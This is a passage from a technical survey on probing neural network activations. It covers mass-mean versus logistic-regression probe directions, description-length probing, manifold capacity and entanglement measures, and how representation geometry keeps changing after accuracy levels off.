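
Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for the difference of means, which they called the mass-mean direction:

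*θ* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋,

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average activations of true and false statements. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and some unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. A maximum-margin probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the second feature. The means are unaffected if the second feature varies independently of truth. For classifying new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark multiplied *θ* by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which makes the same sort of tilt deliberately. This is a classical method from 1936, linear discriminant analysis.

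They tested the directions by adding them to the activations of Llama 2 models and measuring how far the models' true-or-false answers moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal. With probes trained on statements about cities, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false on the 13-billion-parameter model, while the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and 0.19. The two kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the test statements. On the 70-billion-parameter model most of the advantage disappeared, with mass-mean scoring 0.58 and 0.89 and logistic regression 0.55 and 0.99.

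Later work has not established the mass-mean direction as a general replacement for logistic regression. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, Gao and colleagues' tuned logistic probe was on average 3.96 percentage points more accurate at the best layer than a plain mean-difference probe. But when they repeatedly dropped 20% of the training data, the mean-difference direction usually changed less than the tuned probe's. Tuning the penalty also made the logistic probe more stable, with a median similarity between repeated fits of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for a fixed penalty. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a logistic probe can separate classes better because it uses every training activation, while the mean difference depends only on the two class centers.

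Different probes can learn very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained three probes to predict which side a model follows when its instructions conflict. It compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Probe | Best balanced accuracy | Mean cosine with logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 0.069 |
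| Mean difference with covariance correction | 0.97 | 0.296 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 1 |

The two mean-based directions had an average cosine of 0.022. Surface features of the prompts alone gave an accuracy of about 0.80, so the plain mean difference barely improved on them. Marks and Tegmark proved that the corrected direction and the logistic-regression direction are the same given infinite data and equal covariances in both classes. The cosine between them here was 0.296, so a real experiment can be far from those conditions.

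A low cosine does not always mean that two probes use different information. Consider the weight vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) on activations whose second coordinate hardly varies. Their cosine is −0.92, yet they rank the examples almost identically. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* corrects for this by weighting the comparison with the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*).

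This quantity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes transferred to other kinds of statements, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ordinary cosines well below 1 as a sign of genuinely different directions. Such cosines do show that the weight vectors point in different directions, but the probes may still respond to the same things in practice.

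### Maximum-margin probes pick up correlated features

Maximizing the margin can also make a probe use features other than the concept it is meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this in a setting chosen to favor the probe. The activation has two separate parts, one for the concept and one for other features, and the concept part alone separates the classes perfectly. The maximum-margin probe still puts weight on the other features if they separate the points nearest the boundary of the best concept-only probe.

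The proof tilts the concept-only probe slightly toward the other features. This moves the nearest points farther from the boundary, because the other features agree with those points' labels. The remaining points started farther away, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, so the concept-only probe can't be the maximum-margin one.

Four points illustrate the result. Let the first coordinate represent the concept and the second something else, with class A at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and class B at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate has 100% accuracy and a margin of 1. The maximum-margin probe weights both coordinates equally and has a margin of 1.41. The second coordinate averages zero in both classes, so it has no overall correlation with the label, and its sign matches the label only at the two points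 nearest the first probe's boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The mean difference points exactly along the first coordinate here, but not in general. If class A were at (1, 1) and (3, 1), with class B again its mirror image, the second coordinate would correlate with the label throughout, and the mean difference would include it too.

Unpenalized logistic regression approaches the hard-margin SVM solution, so Kumar and colleagues' argument applies to it after long training. They were concerned with methods that delete a concept by removing the direction a probe finds. In their experiments, such a method removed more of the features needed for the main task when the task and the concept were more strongly correlated.

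### What the weights can show when accuracy cannot

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses the weights as its main evidence. The study trained a probe for each of six kinds of moral content, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Each probe distinguished moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones. For comparison, the study trained six more probes in the same way on non-moral properties such as tense, sentiment and topic.

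All twelve probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, while the non-moral directions averaged 0.013, close to the value for random directions. The moral probes therefore share a component that the others lack, a difference that accuracy alone does not show. This component may reflect emotional tone instead of morality, since the study did not include emotional but non-moral sentences for comparison.

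This result depends strongly on how the labels are designed. When non-moral probes all used the same pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, because every probe had to separate its concept from the same background.

The choice of probe also affects the measured cosines between directions. At the first layer, the average cosine among the moral directions was 0.22 for the trained probes and 0.41 for mean differences, and the trained-probe and mean-difference directions for the same concept had a cosine of about 0.7. The study trained each probe with Adam for 50 epochs on 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, so many directions could separate the classes, and there is no reason to think training found the maximum-margin one. Resampling the training pairs gave fairly stable directions in the middle and later layers, with average cosines above 0.8, but less stable ones in the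 early layers.

### Which readings still move at the ceiling?

Cross-entropy depends on the size of each score, so it can change when accuracy can't. Comparing separable classes by their training cross-entropy requires a fixed penalty, because without one it goes to zero for all of them. If the earlier points at ±1 and ±2 and the later ones at ±3 and ±4 are rescaled to the same overall spread, the training cross-entropy with λ = 0.01 falls from 0.054 to 0.038 between the two stages. The rescaling is needed because larger activations alone would lower the cross-entropy.

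Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard a concept is to learn from the activations by its description length, the total number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. In one version, called the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of *t₁* labels without a probe, which takes *t₁* log₂ *K* bits for *K* classes. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode and decode the next block, and retrain it after each block on all the labels sent so far. The description length is short when a probe predicts well from few examples.

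They applied this to part-of-speech tags in ELMo, with the random control labels of Hewitt and Liang as a comparison.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

The first and second layers differ by 0.2 points in accuracy, and changing the random seed reversed their order. The second layer's description length is 20% longer than the first's, and that order stayed the same across seeds. On the word vectors, accuracy is higher for the random labels than for the real tags, but the random labels take almost twice as many bits.

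These probes had two hidden layers, so the figures do not measure linear structure, although the same calculation works with a linear probe. Description length also reaches a minimum once a probe trained on the first block predicts all the later labels with near certainty. Only the bits used to encode the first block's labels then remain, and further changes in the activations no longer affect the total.

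| Reading | When accuracy is at its ceiling | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cross-entropy, no penalty | approaches zero for any separable classes | training time |
| Training cross-entropy, fixed penalty | still moves | penalty strength, scale of the activations |
| Scaled SVM margin | still moves | number of examples, outliers, units of each coordinate |
| Weight direction | still moves | penalty, training time, directions with little variance |
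| Description length | moves until the first block is enough | block sizes, type of probe |

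## What do manifold capacity and entanglement measure that accuracy does not?

The margin, the cross-entropy and the other measures that keep changing after accuracy levels off all describe one trained probe. Manifold capacity measures how many dimensions a researcher can discard at random before the classes stop being linearly separable, so it doesn't depend on any single probe. Entanglement measures compare distances within classes with distances between them, which requires no hyperplane.

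### Discarding dimensions until separation fails

Suppose each activation has 4,096 entries and a hyperplane separates two classes perfectly. A random projection onto *k* dimensions replaces the 4,096 entries with *k* random combinations of them. A hyperplane can almost always still separate the classes when *k* is large, but usually can't when *k* is very small. Let *p*(*k*) be the share of these projections after which some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes.

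The critical dimension, *N\**, is roughly the number of dimensions at which *p*(*k*) passes one half. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, define it as a sum over *k* from 1 to *d*,

*N\** = Σ (1 − *p*(*k*)),

which is close to the halfway point when *p*(*k*) rises symmetrically from 0 to 1. Manifold capacity is *P*/*N\**, where *P* is the number of classes. A higher capacity means that the classes stay separable in fewer dimensions.

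In manifold capacity, a manifold is the cloud of activations that share a label, and it doesn't have to be a smooth surface. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, attribute these clouds to variability in a network's responses to stimuli. Only the outer shape of a cloud matters for a linear classifier, because a hyperplane with every point of a class on one side also has every weighted average of those points on that side.

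### Why some projections fail

Multiplying each activation *hᵢ* by its label *yᵢ* gives *zᵢ = yᵢhᵢ*. A weight vector *w* separates the classes if *w · zᵢ* > 0 for every example. No *w* can do this if some combination of the *zᵢ*, with nonnegative coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero, because the dot product of *w* with that combination would have to be both positive and zero. If no such combination exists, some *w* separates the classes.

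The combinations of the *zᵢ* with nonnegative weights form a cone with its tip at the origin. Projecting onto *k* dimensions erases the other *d − k*. Separation fails when some point of the cone other than the tip lies entirely within the erased dimensions, which happens more often when the cone is wide.

The width of the cone therefore determines the critical dimension. Chun and colleagues compute it as

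*N\** = average of ‖Π(*t*)‖²,

where *t* is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and Π(*t*) is the point of the cone closest to *t*. If the cone were a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, this average would be exactly *m*, so the formula extends the ordinary idea of dimension to cones. It agrees with the sum to within about half a dimension.

*Two Speeds of Learning* gives an equivalent formula that is easier to picture. In it, *N\** is the average of ‖*v − t*‖², where *t* is a random weight vector and *v* is the closest vector to *t* that puts no activation on the wrong side of the boundary. A small *N\** means that a random weight vector needs only a small change to separate the classes, so the classes are easy to separate.

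Two extreme cases show the range for 256 activations in two classes:

- **All activations are perpendicular to one another.** Each activation then tests a separate component of *t*. Half the time that component has the right sign and needs no correction. Otherwise the correction moves it to zero. The average squared correction is 1/2 per activation, so *N\** = 128 and the capacity is 2/128, or about 0.016.
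- **Each class has collapsed to a point, and the two points are opposite.** All the *zᵢ* are now identical, so *t* has to pass only one test. This gives *N\** = 1/2 and a capacity of 4.

The first value matches Cover's count, by which half of all labellings of 256 points are separable in 128 dimensions. Shuffled labels would give the same average *N\** for any 256 activations in general position if *d* is at least 256. A capacity near 0.016 therefore means that the real labels are about as hard to separate as random ones.

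The second value is the maximum. The cone always contains at least one ray, so *N\** can't fall below 1/2 and the capacity of two classes can't exceed 4. The earlier example of four points on a line reaches this maximum at both stages. The scaled margin rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but all the *zᵢ* point in the same direction at both stages, so the cone doesn't change. Multiplying an activation by a positive number never changes the cone. Capacity therefore depends on the activations' directions from the origin, not their distances, and it can stay the same when the margin changes.

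### How to compute it

Testing many random projections for each value of *k* is slow. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give a faster procedure:

1. Take a sample of activations from each class.
2. Assign each class the label +1 or −1, and multiply its activations by that label.
3. Draw a random vector *t*.
4. Find the closest vector *v* that puts no activation on the wrong side. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem with fast solvers.
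5. Record ‖*v − t*‖² and the weight that the solver gives to each activation. Only activations that end up exactly on the boundary can have a positive weight.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, average the squared distances to get *N\**, and divide the number of classes by it.

*Two Speeds of Learning* used 30 activations per class, 200 random vectors and 50 repeats. It kept the samples small partly because the method assumes the classes are separable in the full space, which is usually true of small samples.

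As Chun and colleagues point out, the procedure has no regularization strength to choose and no split into training and test data. But the capacity it gives depends on the number of activations, so comparisons need equal sample sizes. For example, 60 mutually perpendicular activations give a capacity of 0.067, while 256 give 0.016.

### From single points to whole classes

Capacity began as a property of single points. Cover's result means that a hyperplane can separate about two randomly labelled points per dimension, so the capacity of points is 2. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended this to separation with a margin, using methods from statistical physics. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, gives Gardner's formula for a margin *κ* and points whose coordinates have a variance of 1:

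capacity = 1 / ∫ (*t* + *κ*)² φ(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from −*κ* to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. With *κ* = 0 this gives 2. Requiring a margin of 1 reduces it to 0.52, so a hyperplane can handle only about a quarter as many points.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, replaced the points with manifolds. All activations caused by pictures of one dog, for example, must fall on the same side of the hyperplane, whatever the dog's position or size in the picture. If each manifold varies in *D* dimensions, they showed that

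1/2 ≤ 1/capacity ≤ 1/2 + *D*.

Manifold capacity is highest when the manifolds shrink to points and lowest when they grow without limit in all *D* dimensions. To keep a manifold of unlimited size on one side, a hyperplane must run parallel to all the directions in which the manifold varies. For *P* manifolds this uses up *PD* dimensions, and the hyperplane has to separate the *P* centers in the dimensions that are left. With *D* = 10, the capacity therefore lies between 0.095 and 2.

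Chung's thesis also applied the theory to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and found that the network changes the manifolds in ways that raise their capacity. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach for networks trained to recognize objects.

These studies give the manifolds random labels. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes the resulting capacity as the largest number of objects that a hyperplane can classify in random two-way tasks. Chun and colleagues instead use one fixed labelling, with true items on one side and false items on the other.

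The choice makes a large difference, as two single activations show. Let one belong to class A and the other to class B, with an angle of *φ* degrees between *z*₁ and *z*₂. For this fixed labelling,

*N\** = 1/2 + *φ*/180.

The capacity is 4 if the activations point in opposite directions (*φ* = 0), 2 if they are perpendicular, and close to 1.33 if they point in almost the same direction (*φ* near 180). If both activations had the same label, the angle would be 180 − *φ*. Random labels are equally likely to match or differ, so the average *N\** is 1 and the capacity is 2, whatever the angle between the activations.

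With random labels, the arrangement of single points doesn't affect capacity as long as they are in general position. The arrangement matters for manifolds because all the activations in a class must have the same label. With a fixed labelling, it matters even for single points. Capacities measured with random labels are therefore not on the same scale as those measured with a fixed labelling.

Capacity also depends on the proportion of positive labels. For single points, it grows roughly like 1/(*f* |log *f*|) when only a small fraction *f* is positive. Chung and colleagues found that sparse positive labels increase capacity for manifolds only if the manifolds are compact enough, with *f* times the squared radius well below 1.

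### Effective radius and dimension

Capacity is one number, so it doesn't show why separation became easier. The effective radius *R* and effective dimension *D* help explain why. Both come from the weights recorded in step 5 of the procedure.

For each random vector *t*, the weighted average of a class's activations is its anchor point. Anchor points are similar to the support vectors of an SVM, except that every *t* can produce a different one. Their average over all draws is the center of the manifold, *s*⁰, and each anchor point deviates from it by some vector *s*¹. Approximately,

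*R*² = average of ‖*s*¹‖² / ‖*s*⁰‖²,

*D* = average of (*s*¹ · *t*)² / ‖*s*¹‖².

A radius of 1 means that the deviations are typically as long as the distance from the origin to the center. To see why the second formula measures dimension, suppose a manifold varies along only one line. The component of *t* along that line has an average square of 1, so *D* = 1. If the manifold is a ball in 10 dimensions, the deviation can line up with the part of *t* in those dimensions, which has an average squared length of 10, so *D* = 10.

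*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* relates these quantities to capacity by the approximation

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/*R*²) / *D*.

| Effective radius *R* | Effective dimension *D* | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 |

Halving the radius raises the capacity by a factor of 2.5, and halving the dimension then doubles it. A change in radius can also offset a change in dimension. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that capacity stays constant as long as *R*√*D* does. This is only roughly true in the approximation, where going from *R* = 0.5 and *D* = 5 to *R* = 0.25 and *D* = 20 keeps *R*√*D* the same but lowers the capacity from 1.0 to 0.85. Two layers can therefore have similar capacities even if one has compact classes that vary in many directions and the other has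 wide classes that vary in a few.

The approximation breaks down for very compact classes. With *R* = 0.1 and *D* = 10 it gives 10.1, which is impossible because two classes can't exceed 4. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, add a third factor, the utility Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1:

capacity = Ψ (1 + 1/*R*²) / *D*.

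In the impossible example, Ψ could be at most 0.4. Because capacity also depends on Ψ, it can change even when the radius and dimension stay the same.

### When classes vary together

The original theory assumed that manifolds have random positions and orientations, but real classes are often related. The manifolds for "cat" and "dog" may have similar centers, and a change in lighting may shift both in the same direction.

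Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, worked out the effect for manifolds that are spheres. Let *r* be the radius of the spheres and *r*₀ the distance of their centers from the origin. Let *ψ* be the correlation between the centers and *λ* the correlation between the directions in which the spheres vary. For a given number of dimensions and no required margin, the capacity depends only on

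*r*√(1 − *λ*) / (*r*₀√(1 − *ψ*)),

and it falls as this ratio rises. A correlation of 0.75 between the centers has the same effect as moving every center halfway to the origin, which lowers the capacity. A correlation of 0.75 between the directions of variation has the same effect as halving every radius, which raises it. If classes vary along the same directions, a hyperplane has to run parallel to only one set of directions instead of a separate set for each class.

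*Two Speeds of Learning* instead states that shared directions lower capacity. The evidence favors Wakhloo and colleagues, who derived their formula and confirmed it in simulations. The simulations in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* also show capacity rising when classes share directions.

Ignoring these correlations can distort the results. Wakhloo and colleagues found that an earlier correction, which handled only the main correlations between centers, greatly overestimated the capacity of the later layers in the image network ResNet-50.

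### One best hyperplane or many random directions

An SVM can use all *d* dimensions to find the best hyperplane, while manifold capacity averages over random projections, most of which lose part of the best separating direction. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* therefore calls the theory behind manifold capacity an average-case analog of the SVM.

*Two Speeds of Learning* illustrates the difference with two Gaussian classes in a plane. Their means are at (*μ*, 0) and (−*μ*, 0). Both have a standard deviation of *σ*₁ along the line joining the means and *σ*₂ across it. The best boundary is always the vertical line halfway between them, with an accuracy of Φ(*μ*/*σ*₁), so the spread across the line has no effect on it. If a classifier can use only the position of each point along a direction at angle *θ* to the best one, its highest possible accuracy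 is

Φ( *μ* |cos *θ*| / √(*σ*₁² cos² *θ* + *σ*₂² sin² *θ*) ).

The table gives the results for *μ* = 2 and *σ*₁ = 1. The last column averages over all angles.

| Shape of the classes | *σ*₂ | Best accuracy | Accuracy at 45° | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles pointing at each other | 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 96% |
| Circles | 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 86% |
| Parallel pancakes | 10 | 97.7% | 57.9% | 63% |

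Almost any direction separates the needles well, but only a narrow range separates the pancakes. When Chou and colleagues varied *σ*₂ over two orders of magnitude, the accuracies of the best linear classifier and an SVM stayed flat while the critical dimension rose steadily.

Multiplying every second coordinate by 100 turns the needles into the pancakes. Rescaling of this kind changes neither the best linear accuracy nor the score proposed by Wei and colleagues. It does change capacity, because capacity depends on random projections, which treat all directions alike.

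Whether the change matters depends on what reads the activations. Suppose a researcher estimates the mean-difference direction from 10 examples per class, and the true means are 4 units apart. For the pancakes, the typical error perpendicular to the true direction is about 4.5 units, which turns the estimated direction by roughly 45 degrees and can reduce accuracy to around 58%. For the needles, the typical error is only 0.045 units. Chou and colleagues argue similarly that a later part of a network also learns from limited data, and that several parts may need to extract different information from the same activations.

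The margin can also be small when the capacity is high. If class A has points at 0.01 and 2, and class B has points at −0.01 and −2, the margin is only 0.01, or 0.005 after dividing by the largest norm. The capacity is still 4, because all the *zᵢ* point the same way.

### Two measures of entanglement

Entanglement measures describe how far points of different classes mix. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) used the soft nearest neighbor loss, which compares each point's closeness to its own class with its closeness to all other points. For example *i*, let

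same(*i*) = the sum of exp(−‖*hᵢ − hⱼ*‖²/*T*) over all other examples *j* in its class,

all(*i*) = the same sum over all other examples in any class.

The loss is then

−(1/*n*) Σ log( same(*i*) / all(*i*) ).

The soft nearest neighbor loss is close to zero if each point's neighbors are mostly from its own class, and about 0.69 if two large classes of equal size mix completely. The temperature *T* sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance.

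In the four-point example with *T* = 1, the loss falls from 0.025 to almost zero between the earlier and later stages. With *T* = 100, it falls from 1.04 to 0.80. (These values can exceed 0.69 because each point has one neighbor in its own class and two in the other.) Frosst and colleagues removed the dependence on *T* by taking the lowest loss over all temperatures. In this example, the result is zero at both stages, because each point's nearest neighbor is already in the same class and the other points have a negligible effect on the loss when *T* is very small. This version of the loss can therefore reach its limit even earlier than accuracy.

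Entanglement in this sense is different from linear separability. Suppose class A has points at (1, 0.25), (2, 0.25) and so on up to (10, 0.25), and class B has points directly below them at a height of −0.25. A horizontal line separates the classes perfectly, yet every point's nearest neighbor belongs to the other class. If class A instead forms two tight clusters and class B forms a third between them on the same line, every point's nearest neighbor belongs to its own class, but no hyperplane can separate the classes.

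The second measure is the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between them:

Σᵢ ‖*hᵢ* − *μ*(*yᵢ*)‖² / Σ_c *n_c* ‖*μ_c* − *μ*‖²,

where *μ*(*yᵢ*) is the mean of example *i*'s class, *n_c* and *μ_c* are the size and mean of class *c*, and *μ* is the overall mean. In the four-point example the ratio drops from 0.11 to 0.02, although accuracy and capacity both stay at their maximum. It doesn't change if all activations double in size.

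The ratio counts variation in every direction equally, including directions that don't affect the boundary. For the Gaussian classes above it is 0.25 for the needles, 0.5 for the circles and 25 for the pancakes. Studies of neural collapse, the shrinking of each class toward a single point late in training, use a related measure,

trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / *C*,

where Σ_W and Σ_B are the covariance matrices within and between classes, Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, and *C* is the number of classes. This version counts only variation along directions in which the class means differ. It equals 0.125 for all three shapes. Two studies could therefore both report a ratio of within-class to between-class variance and reach opposite conclusions about whether the same representation changed.

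### Why dimension is not separability

Many studies also report the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a cloud of activations occupies. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, it is

(Σ *λᵢ*)² / Σ *λᵢ*².

The result is 10 if the variance is spread evenly over 10 directions, and close to 1 if one direction contains nearly all of it.

The participation ratio of all activations together doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling them can't change it. Computing it separately for each class uses the labels but still ignores where the other classes are. In the Gaussian example, each needle and each pancake has a participation ratio of 1.02, since both are long in one direction and thin in the other. The needles are easy to separate in most directions because they point at the other class, while the pancakes are hard to separate because they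 lie across from it.

Other spectral measures, such as numerical rank (roughly the number of directions with more than negligible variance), have the same limitation because they use only the variances along the principal axes. Chou and colleagues call the participation ratio task-agnostic for this reason. Effective dimension does take the labels into account, because the anchor points that define it depend on all the classes. Chung and colleagues showed that for small manifolds, effective dimension is often much lower than an estimate from the variances alone.

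We therefore can't tell from a falling participation ratio whether classes are becoming easier or harder to separate. Capacity tends to rise if the activations lose directions in which each class varied, but it falls if they lose the directions that distinguished the classes.

### When accuracy and capacity rise together

In the Gaussian example, capacity changes while the best accuracy stays the same. In another setting, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* proves that each determines the other.

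The theorem concerns a two-layer network whose inputs are random Gaussian vectors. The probability of a positive label depends on a single hidden direction in the input. Both layers start with random weights, and only the first is trained, with one step of gradient descent on the squared error at learning rate *η*. The number of training examples, the input dimension and the number of neurons all grow toward infinity in fixed proportions.

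With these assumptions, the gradient step adds approximately one pattern to the first layer's weights, and that pattern is correlated with the hidden direction. A larger *η* adds more of it, so the neurons contain more information about the label. The paper proves that a larger *η* always gives a higher capacity, and that

accuracy = *g*(capacity)

for some function *g* that always increases. Anyone who knew *g* and the exact accuracy could therefore calculate the capacity.

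Capacity has a narrower meaning in the formal proof than in the rest of the theory. It is the number of single labelled inputs per neuron that a hyperplane can separate, with labels drawn from the task. This number equals Cover's value of 2 if the neurons contain no information about the label, and it rises as they gain information.

The theorem covers only the first gradient step, because a key approximation in the proof may fail after more steps. The function *g* also depends on the proportions between neurons, inputs and training examples, so it can differ between networks. No such function can hold for all representations, because the needles and the pancakes have the same best accuracy but different critical dimensions.

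Even where the theorem applies, a finite test set may be too small to reveal a change in capacity.

### Two kinds of plateau

Accuracy can therefore level off for two different reasons while a geometric measure keeps changing.

In a resolution plateau, both measures depend on the same underlying quantity, but accuracy has become too insensitive to show the change. For example, when two round Gaussian classes move from 6 to 8 standard deviations apart, accuracy barely changes, though a large enough test set would reveal the difference.

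In the other kind of plateau, accuracy and capacity depend on different quantities. When needles turn into pancakes, the best probe's accuracy stays at exactly 97.7%, so adding test items would not reveal a change. Capacity falls because fewer probe directions work well.

Adding noise to the activations can help distinguish the two in simple cases. For example, a researcher could add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction and retrain the probe.

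| Change in the classes | Best accuracy before and after the change | The same with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance grows from 6 to 8 | 99.87% → 99.997% | 91.0% → 96.3% |
| Needles turn into pancakes | 97.7% → 97.7% | 81.4% → 81.4% |

The noise lowers the first pair of accuracies from the ceiling, which makes a difference of five points easy to measure. It lowers the second pair equally, because the distance between the means and the spread along the line joining them are the same for both shapes. But a probe trained on only a few examples could do much worse on the pancakes. A study that reports only a flat accuracy curve and a changing capacity curve leaves both explanations open.

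## Does geometry keep changing during training after accuracy levels off?

In image classifiers and language models, the geometry of the activations often keeps changing long after accuracy has nearly leveled off. Researchers can track these changes by running the same inputs through the same layer at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one point in training). Some of the changes are gains in separability that accuracy is too coarse to show. Others are changes in which neurons or directions the network uses, and accuracy would not show these however many test items were used.

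### Classes tighten after training error reaches zero

The first clear case came from image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven datasets, for 300 or 350 passes through the training images, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training long after the networks classified essentially every training image correctly. Training accuracy could hardly rise after that point, but the cross-entropy could still fall.

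During this late period, four changes took place in the last layer, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse:

- The activations of each class shrank toward the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With *C* classes, the cosine between any two of them approached −1/(*C* − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes, which is as far apart as *C* equally spaced directions can be.
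- The weight vectors of the network's own final classifier lined up with the class means.
- The network's decisions came to match a simple rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

They tracked the shrinkage with trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/*C*, a ratio that includes only variation along directions in which the class means differ. For two round Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 and means Δ apart, this ratio equals 2/Δ² and the best accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), so each determines the other. When the means move from 6 to 8 standard deviations apart, the ratio falls from 0.056 to 0.031, while accuracy rises by only 0.13 percentage points. In this simple case, accuracy still depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread, but it is already too close to 100% to change much.

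Collapse also makes different kinds of probe find the same direction. If two classes have each shrunk to a point, the widest-margin boundary lies halfway between the points and perpendicular to the line joining them, so the hard-margin SVM direction is the same as the direction of the mean difference. Papyan and colleagues proved the equivalent result for any number of classes, provided the class means have reached the symmetric arrangement.

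Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, accuracy on test images rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The largest rise was from 67.8% to 70.8% for a DenseNet on STL10, and the largest fall was from 65.0% to 62.4% for a DenseNet on ImageNet. The networks also became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. But the learning rate dropped tenfold at two points in each training run, so these gains may not come from the tightening.

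Papyan and colleagues measured the tightening on training images, which the network had seen hundreds of times. According to *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. In several other settings, networks with more collapse on the training images did worse on test images or on new tasks. Neural collapse is good evidence that training-set geometry keeps changing after accuracy levels off, but weaker evidence that the classes become easier to separate outside the training set.

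### Four stages in an image classifier

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou and colleagues measured the geometry of test images instead. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and followed the class manifolds in its last layer. Training and test accuracy both levelled off early, but the geometry went through at least four stages:

1. **Clustering.** The manifolds became more compact.
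2. **Structuring.** The manifolds became more aligned with one another.
3. **Separating.** Alignment fell as the manifolds moved apart.
4. **Stabilizing.** The alignment between their centers fell further.

Alignment can refer to the centers of two manifolds or to the directions in which they vary. Wakhloo and colleagues showed that correlated centers lower capacity, while shared directions of variation raise it. A general rise in alignment, as in the second stage, could therefore make the classes easier or harder to separate.

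Chou and colleagues rescaled each measure so that its lowest value during training was 0 and its highest was 1. The rescaled values show the order of the changes, but a tiny change looks the same as a large one.

Lost resolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, a similar VGG network finished with 88.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, which left plenty of room for improvement. The test set's 10,000 images are also enough to detect a change of about one percentage point. If test accuracy stayed flat anyway, at least some of the later changes in geometry probably involved properties that don't affect it.

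Separate experiments with two-layer networks show how one geometric measure can get worse while capacity rises. When Chou and colleagues trained networks in a way that strongly changed their features, the effective radius and dimension of the manifolds both fell at first. Later the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. Capacity is approximately (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*, so going from *R* = 0.5 and *D* = 5 to *R* = 0.6 and *D* = 3 would raise it from 1.0 to about 1.26, even though each class would be wider relative to its center's distance from the origin.

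### A probe at its ceiling for two trillion tokens

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of probe accuracy and margin during training. It studies OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 24 layers and a 2,240-dimensional residual stream. The concepts are Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len".

For each construct, Wilam generated two sets of 720 prompts by varying the names and surrounding text in eight basic code patterns. A token such as "for" had its grammatical role in one set and appeared outside that role in the other, for example in a comment, a string or part of a name. A probe that only recognized the token could therefore not tell the sets apart. Wilam then generated both sets a second time.

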